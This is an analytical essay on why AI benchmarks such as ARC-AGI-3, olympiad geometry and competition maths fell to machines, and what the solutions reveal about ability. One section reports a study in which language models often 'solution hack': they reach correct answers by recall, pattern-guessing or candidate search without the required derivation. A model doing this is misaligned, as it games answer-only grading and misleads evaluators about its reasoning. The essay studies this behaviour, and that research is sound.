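Each part helped, and the records of play suggest why. Without the search, the model correctly predicted the results of all 252 of its earlier moves on a level of ls20, but it planned its route by hand and took 233 moves instead of 65. Without the comparison during play, it treated refuelling stations as reusable and continued for 42 moves after its first wrong prediction, until it ran out of energy. So the program was guiding the play, and when nothing stopped the plan, errors in the program led to matching errors in play. Pfungst looked for the same kind of link between the questioner's movements and the horse's mistakes.

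*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, July 2026) complicates the idea that a model needs an executable program to play well, which the results above might suggest. It compared four versions of one system on the public games. The first only had to keep a description of the game in words. The second also had to keep a program, the third had to simplify that program regularly, and the fourth had to make it reproduce every past observation exactly.

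The fourth version always did best, sometimes narrowly, and used far more computation. But requiring a program didn't reliably help on its own, and with GPT-5.5 the version that kept a description in words beat the one that kept a program. Using a stronger model often mattered more than changing the version. With GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting, even the first version finished every public level, in 41% fewer moves than the human baseline.

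The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Zeng and colleagues removed parts from a system built on a weaker model and tested it on long games, where mistakes in a prose description have more time to add up. All of Rodionov's versions could also run small programs at any time. A formal world model seems to help, but the best models seem to need it less and less. Both studies used public games, though, and Rodionov warns that GPT-5.6 Sol came out after those games, so it may have learned about them in training.

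The contest on hidden games gives similar evidence. In June, the leading entry, from Tufa Labs, had a small open model play by writing and running Python (ARC Prize, 2026). The team found that its handmade tools hurt the model's performance and that letting the model improvise worked better. Tufa Labs won the final contest in December with 72.56%, leaving the $700,000 grand prize unclaimed. Frieder's entry, which had the model keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts, scored 75.56% on the leaderboard shown during the contest.

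GPT-6 Astra seems to build something like a world model even without being told to. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it wrote the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. In one game, it recorded the level, the direction a hub pointed and the lengths of several mechanisms in about a line of symbols. It used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

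### Another method, or the intended ability?

There is a good case that brute force has moved from the game itself to the machine's model of the game. The scoring rule counts moves in the game but not the computation between them. Schema's search can try thousands of sequences inside its program, much as Deep Blue did with chess positions, without lowering its score. A person can imagine only a few, so a machine can use fewer moves than people partly because it can search its own model much faster. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 hidden games, or roughly $340 a game, while people usually finish a game within 20 minutes. Astra would look much less impressive if efficiency were measured in computation or money.

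Search helps only a player who knows the rules. Engineers built the rules of chess into Deep Blue's chips, but in ARC-AGI-3 the machine has to discover the rules and the goal from a small number of moves. The designers mainly wanted to test that discovery, and scoring 99.9% on unfamiliar games seems impossible without it. More reasoning also saved money. With the standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% for about $48,000 at medium reasoning effort. At maximum effort, it scored 62.7% for about $26,000 because it wasted fewer moves. A system that mostly tried things at random and kept what worked would not behave like this.

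A more serious doubt is whether the games were unfamiliar. In the months between the release of the public games and the later tests, developers could have generated many similar games for practice, as ARC Prize suspects happened with the grid puzzles. The hidden games are supposed to differ from the public ones, and one contest entrant found that results on the public games did not predict leaderboard scores well. But developers could also make many other kinds of practice games.

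DiG-bench, which other designers published in August 2026, consists of text games in which the player has to discover hidden rules about short strings of letters and symbols. The games look nothing like ARC's coloured grids. GPT-6 Astra was released a few weeks later, so it probably had little chance to practise on these games. Zeng and colleagues report that it won 19 of the 21 public games at its highest setting with only a basic harness, and all 21 with Schema. Twenty-one games is a small sample, but the result would be surprising if Astra had learned only how to play ARC-AGI-3.

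The best systems seem to have the ability that ARC-AGI-3 was built to test, though in a form that suits a machine. They experiment, form a rule and change it when a prediction fails, but they plan with far more computation than a person could. ARC-AGI-3 has therefore worked better as a test than ARC-AGI-1 did when applied to Wind's search or mvakde's small network.

It is less clear how far the ability extends. The games are small worlds with exact rules, where nothing happens until the player moves and success on a level is unmistakable. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world, called Astra's use of them "*extraordinarily* vindicating". But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) also wrote that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is, and he expected plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. ARC Prize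 seems to agree that something is missing, since it is already planning a fourth version about inventing new ideas.

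## Competition mathematics: algebra, enumeration and proof search

Contestants in competition mathematics know the rules from the start, unlike players of the ARC-AGI-3 games, who have to discover them. The difficulty is finding a way from the question to a proof. The best-known contest is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which has tested school pupils since 1959. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that half of all winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, competed in the IMO when they were young.

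To solve an olympiad geometry problem, a contestant often has to add a point or line that the question doesn't mention. Suppose sides AB and AC of a triangle are equal, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal too. Marking D, the midpoint of BC, and drawing AD splits the triangle in two. The halves have sides of the same three lengths, so they are mirror images and the angles match. The proof is easy once D is there, but a solver could add infinitely many other points, and picking a useful one seems to take insight.

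### AlphaGeometry

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced AlphaGeometry, which combines a deduction engine with a language model. The engine applies fixed rules, such as "two lines perpendicular to a third are parallel", solves simple equations about angles, lengths and ratios, and derives everything it can from the figure. If it runs out of new facts before it reaches the theorem, the language model proposes a construction, such as the midpoint of BC, and the engine starts again with the larger figure. The two programs alternate for up to 16 rounds, and the search pursues up to 512 sets of constructions in parallel.

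The researchers trained the language model without any human proofs. They generated nearly a billion random figures, used the engine to derive facts about them, and traced each fact back to the parts of the figure it depended on. Some proofs needed a point that was not part of the fact's statement, and each such point became an example of a useful construction. This produced 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which included an extra construction.

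AlphaGeometry's test consisted of 30 IMO geometry problems from 2000 onwards. It left out about a quarter of the contest's geometry problems because AlphaGeometry's specialised language couldn't express them. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of the 30, while silver medallists averaged 22.9 and gold medallists 25.9. Its deduction engine solved 14 alone and 18 with hand-written rules for adding points, so the language model seemed to supply the insight that people need. The system also seemed to need fairly little trial and error, since it still solved 21 problems with less than 2% of the search.

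### Replacing the figure with equations

Wu's method, an older technique that the Chinese mathematician Wu Wen-tsün published in the 1970s, turns a geometry problem into algebra without adding extra points.

If AB is the diameter of a circle and C is another point on the circle, the angle at C is a right angle. The usual proof of this theorem adds an extra line from the centre O to C. This makes two triangles, OAC and OBC, each with two equal sides because OA, OB and OC are all radii. Each triangle therefore has two equal angles, labelled a in the first and b in the second. The angles of the large triangle are then a, b and a + b, which add up to 180 degrees, so a + b, the angle at C, is 90 degrees.

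To do the same by coordinates, put O at (0, 0), A at (−r, 0), B at (r, 0) and C at (x, y). Two equations express the problem:

- C is on the circle: x² + y² − r² = 0.
- AC is perpendicular to BC: (x + r)(x − r) + y² = 0.

Multiplying out the second equation gives x² − r² + y² = 0, which is the first equation again. So whenever C is on the circle, the angle is a right angle, and the proof doesn't require anyone to think of drawing OC.

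An olympiad geometry problem produces many equations. Wu's method orders the equations for the given facts so that each introduces a new unknown, then divides the polynomial for the conclusion by each of them in turn, which removes the unknowns one at a time. If the final remainder is zero, the theorem is true, except perhaps in degenerate cases such as a triangle whose corners lie on one line. The method lists those cases. Its proofs consist of large polynomials and explain very little to a human reader.

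Trinh and colleagues had allowed existing software for Wu's method 48 hours per problem and reported that it solved ten. Sinha and colleagues translated the problems again for a different set-up and solved 15, although they couldn't translate four of the 30 problems. Fourteen of the 15 were solved on a laptop within five seconds each. Two of the 15 were among the five that AlphaGeometry had failed to solve. Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's deduction engine, run together without the language model, solved 21 on the same laptop.

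### Adding points at random

*Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes HAGeo, a program that adds points to the diagram, as AlphaGeometry does, but uses no neural network. Its deduction engine is about 20 times as fast as AlphaGeometry's. When the engine can't find a proof, the program adds a few points and tries again, up to 4,096 times with different points.

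In one version, the program chose the points at random and solved 25 of the 30 problems. In the other, it measured the figure and favoured points with a special property, such as a place where three lines cross or a midpoint that lies on a circle, and solved 28. The researchers also found that one of AlphaGeometry's published proofs assumes without proof that three points lie on a line, so they credit AlphaGeometry with 24.

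| Method | Problems solved (of 30) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing proofs in words | 0 |
| Wu's method, first report | 10 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | 14 |
| Wu's method, second attempt | 15 |
| Average IMO contestant | 15.2 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine with hand-written rules for adding points | 18 |
| Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine | 21 |
| Average silver medallist | 22.9 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 (or 24) |
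| HAGeo with random points | 25 |
| Average gold medallist | 25.9 |
| Wu's method and AlphaGeometry | 27 |
| HAGeo with special points | 28 |

A program can therefore match AlphaGeometry's score without learning where to put points. But HAGeo changed the engine as well as the source of the points, so its score doesn't show that AlphaGeometry's language model had learned nothing. AlphaGeometry's own engine solved seven more problems with the language model's suggestions than with the hand-written rules. A faster engine can apparently make up for worse suggestions by trying more of them.

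The 30 problems were also fairly easy by olympiad standards. Duan and colleagues collected 409 others, rated from 1 to 7 for difficulty. With 2,048 attempts per problem, trying random points solved 50% of them and trying special points solved 64%. AlphaGeometry solved 43%, though with a much smaller search than in its original test. Of the 22 hardest problems, special points solved one, while random points and AlphaGeometry solved none. Trying points at random works well when a useful point is easy to hit, and the same seems to be true of AlphaGeometry.

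*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that AlphaGeometry's successor solved 84% of all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 54% for the original. The total includes problems that the original's language couldn't express.

Apart from the one faulty proof, these are real solutions, and there is no sign that the methods would fail on other problems of the same kind. Wu's method also extends to solid geometry, where step-by-step methods struggle. It was a mistake to assume that solving such a problem requires seeing which line to draw. Sinha and colleagues draw a related distinction between resembling human reasoning and having general intelligence. One of them, Siddharth Bhat, compares IMO geometry to a chess endgame, "fixed with little wiggle room".

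### Right answers without a derivation

At the IMO, experts mark written proofs. This takes a long time, so many mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer, which is often a whole number.

A solver can get such an answer without deriving it. Someone asked to add up the first 50 odd numbers might work out the first few totals, 1, 4, 9 and 16, notice that they are squares, and correctly answer 50², or 2,500, without showing that the pattern continues. Guessing from a pattern fails on a well-known puzzle about circles. If straight lines join every pair of points on a circle, then two, three, four and five points divide it into at most 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, but six points give at most 31, not 32. When only the final answer is graded, a guess gets full marks whenever the pattern happens to hold.

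A solver can also recall a formula or try candidates until one fits, instead of deriving the answer. A partial-input baseline wouldn't detect any of these methods, because the solver uses the whole question.

Scores can differ greatly when a program checks each step. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, note that OpenAI's o4-mini scored 99.5%, slightly better than o3, on the 2025 AIME, an American contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. On one of their tests of writing proofs in formal logic, o4-mini scored 6% and o3 22%. Some of the difference comes from the unfamiliar notation, since they also found that models often planned a proof well but made mistakes carrying it out.

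### How often models skip the derivation

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, August 2026) measured how often language models use what it calls solution hacking in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A correct solution counts as a hack if a shortcut replaces an essential step that the question was meant to test, the shortcut doesn't exercise the ability being tested, and the reasoning doesn't establish the answer by itself. The technique alone doesn't determine whether a solution is a hack. For example, checking cases is a legitimate proof if it covers them all, but stopping at the first candidate that fits is a hack if others might fit too.

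In one example, the problem was to find the shape of a hanging elastic rope. The model got stuck on the forces, then gave the shape as a parabola from memory and added a two-line justification. Another problem was about the longest tour through 1,038 evenly spaced points on a circle. A model asserted a formula, checked it for 4, 6 and 8 points, and used it to get the answer.

A third example is less convincing. The problem is to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried primes near there until six of them gave the right product. Ren and colleagues call this a hack because a search replaced the intended number theory. But a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so a matching product proves that the answer is right. Objecting to this solution looks like what Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic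 chauvinism.

To detect hacks on a larger scale, the researchers first had 21 experts label 300 solutions, with one expert per solution. They used some of these labels to tune a panel of three language models, which then judged 3,528 solutions from 11 models by majority vote. The panel agreed with the experts about 75% of the time. It missed 39% of the solutions the experts had labeled hacks and wrongly flagged 17% of the others. Ren and colleagues conclude that their figures are too low. They may be right overall, but the panel disagrees with the experts too often to support fine comparisons between models.

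The panel flagged 2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28% of those to contest problems, and 37% of those to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions from many fields. These figures include solutions with wrong answers. The table shows how flagged solutions affected some models' scores on the contest problems and the exam.

| Model | Correct answers | Share of correct answers flagged | Correct and not flagged |
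|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 23.9% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.8% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

Counting only unflagged answers moves Kimi-K3 up to first place, Gemini 3.1 Pro from fifth to second, and GPT-5.5 from first to third. The flagging rule probably helped Gemini, which was one of the three judges. An answer counted as flagged if two judges flagged it, and no model judged its own answers. Gemini's answers were therefore flagged only if both other judges agreed, while any two of the three could flag an answer by GPT-5.5. Kimi-K3 wasn't a judge, so its rise is easier to trust.

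The researchers also told three of the models to avoid shortcuts and to admit when they couldn't solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest instructions, the share of correct answers fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined to answer 22.5% of the questions. The share of answers that were both correct and unflagged fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%, so flagged solutions accounted for more than half of the drop in correct answers. But on the contest mathematics problems, one version of the instructions raised the share of correct, unflagged answers from 51.9% to 56.2%. Apparently the models could derive some of those answers but took shortcuts unless told not to, so a model that takes a shortcut may still have the ability the question was meant to test.

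Flagged solutions were least common on a physics benchmark (16%) and most common on the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam (42%). Ren and colleagues suggest that whole numbers are easier to search for than formulas. To deal with this, FrontierMath, a 2024 benchmark of very hard problems, used problems whose answers are difficult to guess, but a correct answer still doesn't show how a model found it.

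### Proofs of open problems

Guessing the right answer is not enough when a test requires a formal proof. In Lean, a language for writing proofs, a computer checks that every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules, so people only have to check that the theorem is stated correctly.

An open problem also has no answer key to leak and no designer who might have left clues in the wording. *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes a benchmark of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. It started with 14, chosen so that a program can check a proposed solution. One is to find a polynomial of degree 23 with a particular, very rare kind of symmetry. Checking a candidate is quick, but when the benchmark appeared, no known technique, including large-scale search, could find one. Epoch AI argues that solving any of these problems would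 be "a meaningful advance in the frontier of human knowledge". The solution would be new knowledge even if a machine found it in an unexpected way.

Epoch AI listed in advance what would make an AI's solution weaker evidence of its ability. The AI might propose an ordinary search that a company then runs on a supercomputer for a month. It might find an old result that already contained most of the solution, or people might supply the main ideas. Epoch AI adds that mathematics could turn out to be unusually easy for machines, as chess and Go did.

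By September 2026 AI systems had solved major open problems in many fields of mathematics. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* reports the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers's observation that almost all the most celebrated results from language models were counterexamples. This gave some reason to suspect that the systems were good at only one kind of problem, since a counterexample can suit trial and error, where a single success settles the question. Gowers added that the models could find difficult proofs too. One of the counterexamples was a non-sofic group, an infinite structure that finite ones can't approximate in a certain technical sense. No program can confirm that by checking cases, so this counterexample needed a proof. Another result settled a major question in Ramsey theory, the study of patterns that must appear in any large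 enough structure. Gowers hadn't necessarily expected to see that question solved in his lifetime.

In June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, even the most impressive AI results had come from applying known techniques, and it was hard to tell how common such successes were among important problems. A correct proof can't be a product of a faulty test, but it is still hard to tell how common these successes are because a list of announced proofs leaves out the problems on which the same systems failed.

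### Human understanding

Nobody can reasonably dispute the correctness of a proof that a computer has checked, so mathematicians argue about what such proofs are worth. On September 11, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields medallists, including himself, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. According to Howlett's *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, the declaration came a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics.

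The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but object to companies using those problems as benchmarks. Solving a famous problem used to be "a certain sign of new insights and interesting methods", which other mathematicians would then study, simplify and eventually teach. The medallists call problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They warn that mass-producing verdicts of true or false could damage the field, much as McCarthy complained that chess contests had produced fast programs but little science.

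The emphasis on understanding is older than machines' success at proofs, so it doesn't seem to be just the AI effect, with mathematicians deciding that proofs don't matter much once machines become good at them. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, traces the emphasis to William Thurston, a Fields medallist who in 1994 replaced the question of how mathematicians prove theorems with that of how they advance human understanding. Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, also called expanding human understanding the primary goal of mathematics, three months before the medallists' declaration.

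A problem can be useful even to someone who fails to solve it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He failed, but by experimenting he discovered a rule about powers, which he would not have learned from reading that a machine had proved the theorem. The cubes 1, 8, 27 and 64 differ by 7, 19 and 37. Those numbers differ by 12 and 18, which differ by 6, and taking differences three times gives 6 for any run of consecutive cubes. For fourth powers, taking differences four times always gives 24, and in general, taking differences n times for nth powers gives n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n.

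Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains replies to the medallists from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, and Levent Doğan, a researcher at LMU in Munich. Nguyen points out that mathematicians already use theorems they haven't fully digested. The classification of finite simple groups, for instance, takes up thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. If celebrated problems turn out to need only enough computing power, he says, that "would itself be a discovery" about what requires human ingenuity. Doğan agrees that understanding matters most, but says that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they publish. He argues that it would be strange to blame machines for becoming very efficient at producing what universities reward.

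Nguyen and the medallists disagree less than they appear to. Mathematicians can rely on a theorem with a checked proof even if no one understands the proof, so the result has value that a high score on a faulty benchmark lacks. The medallists argue that a solved problem no longer guarantees that people have learned a new idea, but this doesn't imply that the machine lacks mathematical ability.

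## What the cases share and where they differ

Designers expected both olympiad geometry and the inference tests to require human thinking, but the tests failed for different reasons. In geometry, machines found correct proofs by methods that few contestants would use, while in the inference tests, many of the machines' correct answers came from clues in the wording. The table compares all seven cases.

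| Test | Target ability | Designers' defence | What solved it | What later probing showed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | general intelligence | too many lines to check them all | fast search with hand-tuned evaluation | Deep Blue could do nothing else; later networks learned to judge positions |
| Go | intuitive judgement | even more moves, and no simple way to score a position | learned judgement joined to search | superhuman on average, but loses to ring attacks |
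| Conversation and pronoun puzzles | understanding, common sense | free choice of subject; paired sentences | a persona; training on web text and similar puzzles | GPT-4o seemed no more human than ELIZA; pronoun scores fell under stricter marking |
| Inference and matrix puzzles | understanding, abstract reasoning | many new questions; no language in the matrices | clues in the sentences and answer options | scores dropped sharply without the clues |
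| ARC-AGI-1 | efficient learning | few examples, a new rule for each puzzle, hidden puzzles | program search, test-time training, reasoning models | some right answers came with unintended rules |
| ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 | efficient learning, exploration | longer rules; games without instructions, scored by moves | reasoning models, often with better memory or program-writing | the best model also won games of a very different design |
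| Competition mathematics | mathematical insight | problems that need a new idea | algebra, trying many constructions, language models | the proofs were sound, but models often skip the derivation if only the answer counts |

### Answers that are easy to check

Most of these tests have a fixed format and can be marked quickly. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. A finished sudoku, for example, is quick to check even though solving it takes a long time. If a check is reliable and takes seconds, a developer can run it on a huge number of attempts and train the model on the ones that worked.

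Who can check an answer also affects which methods work. In chess, olympiad geometry and the ARC puzzles, a program can test its own candidates against the rules or the worked examples, and brute-force search did well on these tests. In a Winograd schema, only the examiner has the answer, so a program can't find it by trial and error. Programs trained on text solved those puzzles instead. The Turing test needs human judges, which makes practice slow and expensive, and no program passed it from 1950 until GPT-4.5 did.

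Easy checking doesn't explain when a test gets solved, though. Go is as easy to score as chess but lasted 19 years longer, and language models barely improved on ARC-AGI-1 between 2020 and 2024. The law is also hard to test because, as the essay notes, almost all popular benchmarks of the past ten years are easy to verify, so there are very few hard-to-verify ones to compare them with.

### Reasoning from people to machines

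Designers often judged what a task requires by how they would do it themselves. Levesque and colleagues noticed that they used everyday knowledge to work out what a pronoun refers to, and concluded that a machine would need such knowledge too.

Better psychology wouldn't have prevented this mistake. De Groot's careful studies showed how strong chess players choose a move, but not what a machine needs to choose one. ARC-AGI-2 avoided the mistake by leaving out puzzles that search programs could solve. It was still solved within 20 months, so there must be other reasons these tests get solved.

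One possible explanation is that some designers wanted tests that were cheap to make. *The real reason AI benchmarks haven't reflected economic impacts* suggests that researchers in 2016 thought language models were too weak for useful work, and so may have deliberately chosen simple stand-ins for real tasks. This may fit the inference datasets, which needed hundreds of thousands of sentences from paid workers. It doesn't fit Winograd schemas, which their designers wrote by hand and said would require thought.

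### Repairs that block the last method

Designers usually revise a test to block the workaround they have just seen. Winograd schemas stopped programs from changing the subject, WinoGrande filtered out questions that could be solved by word association, and ARC-AGI-2 was meant to block brute-force search.

Chollet wanted to test what he calls developer-aware generalisation, the ability to handle tasks that neither the system nor its developers had prepared for. Hackett argues that the ARC-AGI-2 repair was weak because longer rules made search require more computation but didn't stop developers from guessing what the hidden puzzles would look like and preparing for them. He thinks undisclosed types of task would have worked better. The 2025 contest winner trained on large numbers of synthetic puzzles, which supports his diagnosis.

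But ARC-AGI-3 has much of what Hackett recommends, since most of its hidden games work differently from the public ones, and it lasted only eight months. Winograd schemas lasted about seven years, ARC-AGI-1 about five years and ARC-AGI-2 20 months. If workarounds were the whole explanation, the test with the most defences against them should have lasted longest, so the models themselves must also have improved a great deal.

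### Cheaper computing

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared the strength of chess and Go programs with the computing power they used. A tenfold increase in power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points in chess and 246 in Go. A player rated 242 points above an opponent can expect to score about 80% against them. Each further gain of that size takes another tenfold increase, so four of them take 10,000 times as much power. Steady progress was therefore possible only because computing kept getting exponentially cheaper.

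Differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in strength among chess programs and 49% among Go programs. These figures probably overstate hardware's contribution, because programming methods also improved over the same years and a simple comparison can't separate the two. Thompson and colleagues themselves cite a finding that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on a single 1994 personal computer. Deep Blue needed a supercomputer only because its builders were limited to the methods of 1997. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites a 2013 study by Grace of chess, Go and three other fields, which found that better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware.

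A better design also helps more when more computing power is available. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of language network. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The study trained only small models and extrapolated from them. It estimates that most of the improvement in efficiency up to 2023 came from two changes whose benefits grow with computing power, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

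Falling costs mattered for ARC-AGI-1. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. At that rate, the o3-preview run that cost $4,560 per puzzle would have cost about $230 per puzzle fourteen months later. By then Gemini 3 Deep Think scored higher for $7.17 per puzzle, partly because newer models needed fewer attempts.

Other tests were solved by methods that never needed much computation. Exploiting the flaw in the RAVEN puzzles took almost none, and Wu's method, which dates from the 1970s, runs on a laptop.

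### "The Bitter Lesson"

The best-known account of why wasteful methods win is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial, error and reward. Sutton argues that in the long run, general methods that can use more and more computation beat methods built on human knowledge. The available computation hardly changes during the few years of a typical project, so researchers can improve a system most easily by adding what experts know. Over a longer period, computation becomes vastly cheaper. Search and learning can use all the added computation, while the hand-built knowledge stops helping and makes the system harder to scale up. Sutton calls the lesson bitter because researchers wanted machines to work as they believed their own minds did, but kept losing to people who didn't share that aim.

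Learned methods did better than handmade ones on pronoun puzzles, where hand-written rules reached 57% and models trained on text reached 90%. On ARC-AGI-3, Tufa Labs likewise found that its handmade tools held its model back. Olympiad geometry is a partial exception, because HAGeo's hand-written rules for choosing points, combined with a faster engine, beat AlphaGeometry's trained language model.

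Several critics reply that Sutton leaves out how much human design went into the winning systems. Nielsen, a physicist and writer, calls Deep Blue a hybrid of search and expert knowledge. Some of that knowledge concerned rooks, which are stronger when no pawn blocks their path up the board. Deep Blue's engineers realised that a blocking pawn in a position to capture might soon move out of the way, so they gave the rook about half the usual credit for an open path. According to the engineers, this rule was critical in the second game against Kasparov. Nielsen guesses that AlphaZero's method would have lost badly to Deep Blue if someone had tried it in 1997. He also complains that Sutton's word "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred, so it doesn't help anyone decide what to build now.

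DeepMind described the self-play version of AlphaGo as mastering Go "without human knowledge". *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (Marcus, 2018) lists what the programmers had built in: the rules, the tree search, the fact that a rotated or reflected board is equivalent, and a convolutional network, which treats a pattern of stones the same wherever it appears. Marcus wrote that he would be astonished if DeepMind could match the result with comparable training but without convolution or something similar. KataGo's later switch to transformers slightly supports Sutton's prediction that built-in knowledge helps at first and becomes unnecessary later. But KataGo still uses tree search and is still given the rules.

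The roboticist Rodney Brooks objects in *A Better Lesson* that learning systems still need human ingenuity, which people now put into designing networks and preparing training data instead of writing rules. He wants researchers to count everything that goes into a solution, including this work and the electricity. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks computation alone solves problems. It is a weaker reply to Sutton, who also wants people to design systems, as long as they build in general ways of discovering knowledge and leave out the knowledge itself.

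Another objection is that Sutton's lesson applies only to some problems. *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) points out that his examples, such as games and speech recognition, are closed-ended, whereas common sense is not. That warning was fair in 2020, but language models have since learned a great deal of everyday knowledge from text. *Epistemic Compression* (2026) argues that the lesson holds only while conditions stay the same, and that simple methods with expert knowledge do better when conditions change. The seven tests can't settle this, because their rules hardly change. The closest case is an opponent who steers KataGo into positions it rarely met in training, where searching ten million positions per move didn't keep it from losing.

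Sutton himself isn't sure that language models support his essay. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Richard Sutton*, he says they use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", because they learn from what people have written. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the lesson. This makes the theory hard to refute, because both the success of language models and their replacement would count as evidence for it. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) criticizes both sides of this debate for relying mostly on assertion and isolated demonstrations.

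The lesson is a reasonable guide to which methods win over decades, but not to whether the winning method has the ability the test was meant to measure.

### Three ways to fall

Some tests were faulty, as shown by a high score from a model given only part of each question, or by a score that dropped sharply when someone removed a clue but left the problem unchanged. The test of arguments and the original RAVEN puzzles showed both signs.

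Chess and olympiad geometry were sound tests of chess and geometry, but programs could succeed at both without thinking as humans do. Neither Deep Blue nor Wu's method relied on unintended clues in the problems.

In a few cases, the system may have acquired the target ability. The best evidence is success on a very different test of the same ability, such as GPT-6 Astra's wins in text games about hidden rules after it had mastered ARC-AGI-3. Studies of a system's inner workings can also provide evidence, as they did for AlphaZero's chess concepts. The common sense of recent language models is probably another such case, although it is less dependable than people's.

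Different systems can solve the same test in more than one of these ways. Deep Blue won at chess through search, and later programs won with networks that had learned to judge positions. On ARC-AGI-1, Wind's program solved a fifth of the private puzzles by another method, while o3 usually gave the rule the designers intended.

People still disagree about several placements:

- **Go.** KataGo's weakness against ring attacks puts it somewhere between exploiting a leftover clue and having the judgement that Go was supposed to require.
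- **The Turing test.** It was faulty as a test of understanding but worked as a test of seeming human.
- **Test-time training on ARC-AGI-1.** A model that adjusts itself to each puzzle seems to be learning. Hackett replies that the winning 2024 system threw away each adjusted model after one puzzle, so nothing it learned could help with the next. Chollet's definition doesn't require a system to keep what it learns, but people normally do.
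- **o3 on ARC-AGI-1.** ARC Prize wrote that o3's improvement "proves that architecture is everything", because more computation wouldn't have let GPT-4 do the same. Hackett thinks OpenAI simply bought the score, with text as long as 55 Bibles for each puzzle. The strong result with only six attempts per puzzle counts against him.
- **ARC-AGI-2.** Poetiq's 75% on the public puzzles was above the 60% average for human test-takers. The Decoder reports that Poetiq hadn't trained the model specially, but also that an observer doubted whether the approach would work outside ARC-AGI.

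Even when a model seems to have the target ability, it may lack other things that come with that ability in people. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported a trial of six models on real tasks from its staff. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top its index of AI capabilities.

### The tests nobody remembers

All seven tests in the table are famous partly because machines did well on them. A test that went unsolved for years without attracting attention, or that researchers quietly dropped, wouldn't be on the list. The cases therefore can't show what share of tests machines solve. They also can't show that easy checking or weak repairs are why a test gets solved, because unsolved tests might have the same features.

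*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) compiles results for 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision, including neglected ones. Only 51% had results from at least three different dates. The rest were tried too rarely for anyone to know whether they were hard.

The researchers then sorted 1,079 records of progress, drawn from the 654 benchmarks with enough data, by the shape of the curve. Scores rose steadily in 460, rose early and then levelled off in 378, and stayed almost flat for a long time before a late jump in 241. A curve can level off because systems have reached the highest possible score, because they are stuck, or because people have lost interest, and these data don't show which. Because scores can jump after a long flat period, a test that has gone unsolved for years shouldn't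 be assumed to be permanently safe.

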